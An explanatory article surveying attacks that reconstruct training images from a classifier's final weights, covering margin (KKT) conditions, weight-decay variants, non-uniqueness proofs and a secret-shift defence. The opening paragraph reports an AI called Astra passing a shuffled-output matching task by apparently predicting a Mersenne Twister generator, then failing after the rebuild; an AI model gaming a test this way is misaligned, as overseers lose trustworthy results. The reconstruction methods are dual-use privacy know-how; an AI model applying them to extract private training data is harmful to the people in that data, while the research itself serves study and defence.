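Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani excluded the affected results and rebuilt the tasks. In one task, Astra had to match a classifier's shuffled outputs to their names. It passed four of five attempts before the rebuild and none of five afterwards. A longer seed would make it impractical to try every seed, but it wouldn't stop an observer from solving for the state of a Mersenne Twister. Preventing that would take a generator whose outputs don't give linear equations, such as a cryptographic one.

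## Reconstructing data from final weights alone

Unknown initial weights usually hide the training data much as noise would. The exception is training in which the weights keep growing until their initial values hardly matter. The final weights then nearly satisfy an equation that contains the training data but not the initial weights, and an attacker can search for images that satisfy it.

### Why the initial weights fade

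A binary classifier with labels y = +1 and y = −1 has a single output f, whose sign gives the predicted class. The logistic loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−yf)), which shrinks as yf grows but never reaches zero. Once the network classifies every example correctly, gradient descent can always lower the loss by enlarging the weights, and it keeps doing so. The direction of the weight vector settles while its length grows, and the initial weights make up a shrinking share of it.

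The hardest examples determine that direction. When yf is large, the slope of the loss is about e^(−yf). If yf is 10 for one example and 12 for another, the first has about 7 times as much influence on the gradient. Once the weights have grown enough to raise these values to 20 and 24, the first has about 55 times as much. Eventually almost all the movement comes from the examples with the smallest yf, which are the ones on the margin.

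*Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) derives its attack from a theorem by Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020). The theorem covers homogeneous ReLU networks, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Doubling the weights of a three-layer network, for example, multiplies its output by eight. Fully connected and convolutional networks generally qualify if they have no skip connections and no biases after the first layer. The theorem also assumes that training steps are infinitely small and that the network at some point classifies every example correctly.

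Under these conditions, the direction of the weights converges to that of a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the maximum-margin problem:

minimise ½|θ|² subject to yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i

At a KKT point, each training example has a coefficient μᵢ, and four conditions hold:

1. θ = μ₁y₁∇f(θ; x₁) + … + μₙyₙ∇f(θ; xₙ), where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights.
2. yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) is at least 1 for every example.
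3. No coefficient μᵢ is negative.
4. μᵢ is zero for every example with yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) above 1.

A network can have several KKT points, and the initial weights may influence which one it approaches. But the same conditions hold at every KKT point, so an attacker can use the conditions without knowing the initial weights.

A linear classifier with two inputs shows how the conditions work. Its output is w·x, so ∇f is the input x. Suppose the training examples are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 3), all with the label +1. The shortest weights that give every example an output of at least 1 are (1, 1), and the outputs are 1, 1 and 6. The first two examples are on the margin, and the weights are their sum, (1, 0) + (0, 1). The third example has a coefficient of zero.

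### Searching for the margin examples

Haim and colleagues start with random candidate images x̂ⱼ and adjust them, together with their coefficients, to minimise

|θ − Σ μⱼyⱼ∇f(θ; x̂ⱼ)|² + 5 Σ max(−μⱼ, 0) + a penalty on impossible pixel values

The first two terms enforce conditions 1 and 3. The attack can't use the other two conditions, because the trained weights can have any length and the attacker doesn't know which output corresponds to 1. Condition 1 holds at any length if the coefficients are rescaled.

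The attacker doesn't need to know the exact number of training images. Haim and colleagues use twice as many candidates as there are real images and assign each of the two labels to half of the candidates. Surplus candidates can take a coefficient of zero or duplicate another candidate.

Their main test used a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, trained to separate animals from vehicles in 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. The network's weights give about 4.07 million equations, and the photographs' pixel values are about 1.54 million unknowns, so there are more equations than unknowns. The attack recovered dozens of the photographs. The 45 best reconstructions are slightly noisy but clearly match particular training images. In *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on a similar network and counted 40 reconstructions out of 500 as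 good, which they defined as an SSIM above 0.4.

This was the first attack to recover a substantial number of training images from a classifier's final weights alone, but the experiment made the task easier by starting the first layer's weights about 250 times smaller than a standard initialization would and by training for a million passes through the data. Reconstructions from networks with standard initial weights were worse, even with only 10 or 50 training images. Reducing the training from a million passes to 10,000 had less effect, and the images were about as good.

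Second, the researchers used the real training set to find the successful reconstructions. They ran the attack 100 times with different settings, which produced 100,000 candidates, and then looked for the candidates closest to each training image. A real attacker would have to pick out the few dozen good images without the training set.

The attack also can't recover the order of training or the path of the weights. The sum in condition 1 is the same in any order, and runs that took different paths can end in the same direction. It can't recover examples off the margin either, because their coefficients are zero. In the linear example, replacing (3, 3) with (5, 0) leaves the final direction unchanged. Consistent with the theory, the good reconstructions in the experiments were all of images on or near the margin.

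### Weight decay and other extensions

Networks converge to a KKT point extremely slowly, which may be why the attack needed small initial weights. Buzaglo and colleagues avoid this problem by attacking networks trained with weight decay. If training minimises the total loss plus ½λ|θ|², the gradient of this sum is zero at the end, so

λθ = −(ℓ₁′∇f(θ; x₁) + … + ℓₙ′∇f(θ; xₙ))

where ℓᵢ′ is the slope of the loss on example i with respect to the output. The final weights are again a weighted sum of gradients, but now the equation holds as soon as training converges, for any smooth loss and with standard initial weights. For some strengths of weight decay, the attack recovered more images than it did from networks with small initial weights. It also worked on a convolutional network, where the original attack had failed.

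Networks with more classes are more vulnerable. Buzaglo and colleagues obtained 101 good reconstructions from a ten-class network trained on 500 images, compared with 40 from a two-class network. They suggest that this is because more classes put more examples on the margin. Larger training sets make reconstruction harder. The attack recovered entire training sets of 10 images from fairly narrow networks, but at most 8% of a 500-image set, even with 1,000 neurons per layer. With 10,000 neurons per layer, it recovered some images from a set of 5,000.

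The equation also depends on the optimizer. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) defines the margin problem for general measures of the weights' size, and changing the measure changes the left side of condition 1. Under AdamW, the rescaled direction û balances weight decay, so the final weights need not be a weighted sum of gradients. The equation fits large language models poorly because they train on most of their text only once or a few times, and training stops while the loss is still well above zero.

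An attacker who has a list of possible training examples can use the equation more easily. *ImpMIA* (2025) keeps the candidates fixed, solves only for their coefficients, and uses each coefficient as a score for whether that candidate was in the training set.

Reconstruction works much better when the initial weights are also known. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* reconstructed 100 CIFAR-10 photographs from a two-layer network with about 1.2 million last-layer weights, and the reconstructions looked identical to the originals.

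### Other datasets that satisfy the same conditions

Haim and colleagues acknowledged that nothing guarantees a unique solution and that they didn't fully understand why their search found real images. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that infinitely many other datasets can minimise the attack's loss equally well if the attacker has no prior knowledge of the data.

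Their proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear in pieces. As long as a change to the input doesn't switch any neuron on or off, the gradient ∇f changes at a constant rate. The gradient at a weighted average of two such inputs is then the weighted average of their gradients. This allows two ways of building a new dataset:

- **Merging:** Take two examples with the same label and the same active neurons. Replace them with one example at their average, weighted by μ₁ and μ₂, and give it the coefficient μ₁ + μ₂.
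- **Splitting:** Replace one example x with x + av and x − bv, where v is any direction and neither move switches a neuron or changes the predicted class. Divide the coefficient so that the weighted average of the two new examples is still x.

In the linear example, merging (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5) with a coefficient of 2. Splitting the merged example can give (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), each with a coefficient of 1. All three datasets produce the weights (1, 1), and every example has an output of exactly 1, so knowing the margin wouldn't help the attacker choose between the datasets.

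When an example is split in two, the new points usually can't move far apart before a neuron turns on or off. But they can be any distance apart along a direction of the input space in which every training example is zero. Suppose the linear classifier has a third input that is zero in every training example. That input's weight is then zero at the KKT point, so the example (1, 0, 0) can be split into (1, 0, 1000) and (1, 0, −1000), each with half the coefficient. Both points give the same output as the original example, and their large values cancel in the sum.

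Refael and colleagues prove this for two-layer ReLU networks. If the training examples don't span the input space, then for any distance r there is a dataset that satisfies the conditions exactly, with every example on the margin and farther than r from every real training example. Training examples can't span the input space when there are fewer of them than input dimensions, as with 500 CIFAR-10 photographs of 3,072 values each.

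They also show that splitting can still move points far when the data barely use a direction, or when the network only approximately satisfies the conditions. In the second case, the distance their theorem guarantees grows as the network gets closer to a KKT point. They conclude that longer training makes a network less vulnerable, whereas Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved the reconstructions. The theorem shows that distant alternatives exist but doesn't show that a search will end at one, and the paper's main experiments don't vary the length of training.

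### How much the attack depends on prior knowledge

Even simple knowledge about the data can rule out many alternatives. For example, if a corner pixel is black (zero) in every training image and pixel values can't be negative, no split can change that pixel, because one of the two copies would need a negative value.

Refael and colleagues tested what happens as this knowledge gets weaker. They trained a two-layer network on 500 random 784-dimensional points at distance 1 from the origin, then started the attack from candidates at various distances from the origin. The five best reconstructions were farther from the real data when the starting distance was wrong, but the attack's loss ended between 330 and 332 in every run, so an attacker can't use the loss to tell a good run from a bad one. None of these runs got close to zero loss, so they didn't find the exact alternatives from the theorem.

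In a second experiment, Refael and colleagues attacked networks equivalent to ones trained on CIFAR-10 images with a constant added to every pixel. The attacker didn't know about the shift and used no penalty on pixel values. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions showed only vague features of a few training images, and many looked like averages of several images, as expected from merging. With a shift of 5, the attack failed completely. They suggest adding a secret shift as a defence, but note that an attacker might be able to work out the shift from the model.

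### Realistic images that were never in the training set

A reconstruction can look like a natural photograph and still be wrong. Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Reconstruction*, looked for images on which a classifier would train to the known final weights. They started the search from random noise, from the real training images, or from other CIFAR-10 photographs that the classifier had never seen. The last two columns give the squared distance between the known weights and the weights that the reconstructed images produced:

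| Starting images | Images at the end | Linear classifier | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Noise | 0.0011 | 0.00006 |
| Real training images | Close to the training images | 0.0014 | 0.0017 |
| Other photographs | The same other photographs | 0.0030 | 0.0064 |

With one hidden layer, the noise matched the known weights far more closely than the images resembling the training data did. Ambiguity is expected for the linear classifier, because its 3,073 weights are barely enough to determine one image. The network with one hidden layer has almost 19 million weights, so a shortage of equations is a less likely explanation there.

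Runkel and colleagues then repeated the test with the attack by Buzaglo and colleagues. When they started it from unseen photographs, most results again resembled those photographs, and only one training image appeared. Starting from noise worked better, but only after they carefully tuned the noise level. Even then, one of five plausible-looking reconstructions didn't correspond to any training image, and an attacker without the training set couldn't have known which one.

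### When the true data are the only solution

As Shen and colleagues proved, the conditions can determine the data if the activation is a cubic or higher power. In a two-layer network with a cubic activation, the output is

f(x) = a₁(w₁·x)³ + … + aₘ(wₘ·x)³

and condition 1 gives, for every neuron j,

wⱼ = 3aⱼF(wⱼ), where F(w) = Σ μᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·w)²xᵢ

The attacker knows wⱼ and aⱼ, so each neuron gives the value of F at one point. F is a quadratic polynomial, so its values at enough different points determine it. The attacker can then use F to calculate a sum of three-way products of the margin examples. If these examples are linearly independent and all have length 1, the sum can be split into them in only one way.

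Merging two examples into their average fails here because a cubic activation is curved, so the merge would change the equations. For example, the average of the inputs 1 and 3 is 2, whose cube is 8, but the average of their cubes is 14.

For a network with d inputs, the theorem requires at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons. That is 307,720 for handwritten digits and about 4.7 million for CIFAR-10 photographs, whereas the networks that Haim and colleagues attacked had 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer.

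The theorem also implicitly fixes the number of margin examples. By condition 1, every neuron's weights are a weighted sum of these examples. If the examples left out a direction of the input space, no neuron would have a component in that direction and the neurons couldn't determine F there, so the examples must span the whole space. They must also be linearly independent, so their number must equal the input dimension, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 photographs.

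This is why the uniqueness theorem doesn't contradict the theorem about arbitrarily distant alternatives, which requires an unused direction. If there were such a direction, a cubic activation wouldn't prevent those distant splits, because moving an example along that direction changes no neuron's value. The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to the networks in the image experiments, which had ReLU activations and far fewer training images than input dimensions. It also assumes that its conditions hold exactly, and Shen and colleagues leave approximate recovery to future work.

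Even when the solution is unique, the attacker has to find it. Shen and colleagues' sample splitting can help by lowering the attack's loss, which Refael and colleagues' splits leave unchanged. In a test with Loo and colleagues' known-start attack on 100 images, sample splitting improved 21 of 25 selected reconstructions, both for CIFAR-10 photographs and for handwritten digits. The poorly reconstructed photographs changed little.

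When they tested the original attack by Haim and colleagues on 500 images, a lower loss didn't always mean better images. Without sample splitting, the loss fell steadily throughout the search, but the images improved at first and then got worse, so an attacker who saw only the loss wouldn't have known when to stop. With splitting, the images began to improve again around the times of the splits.
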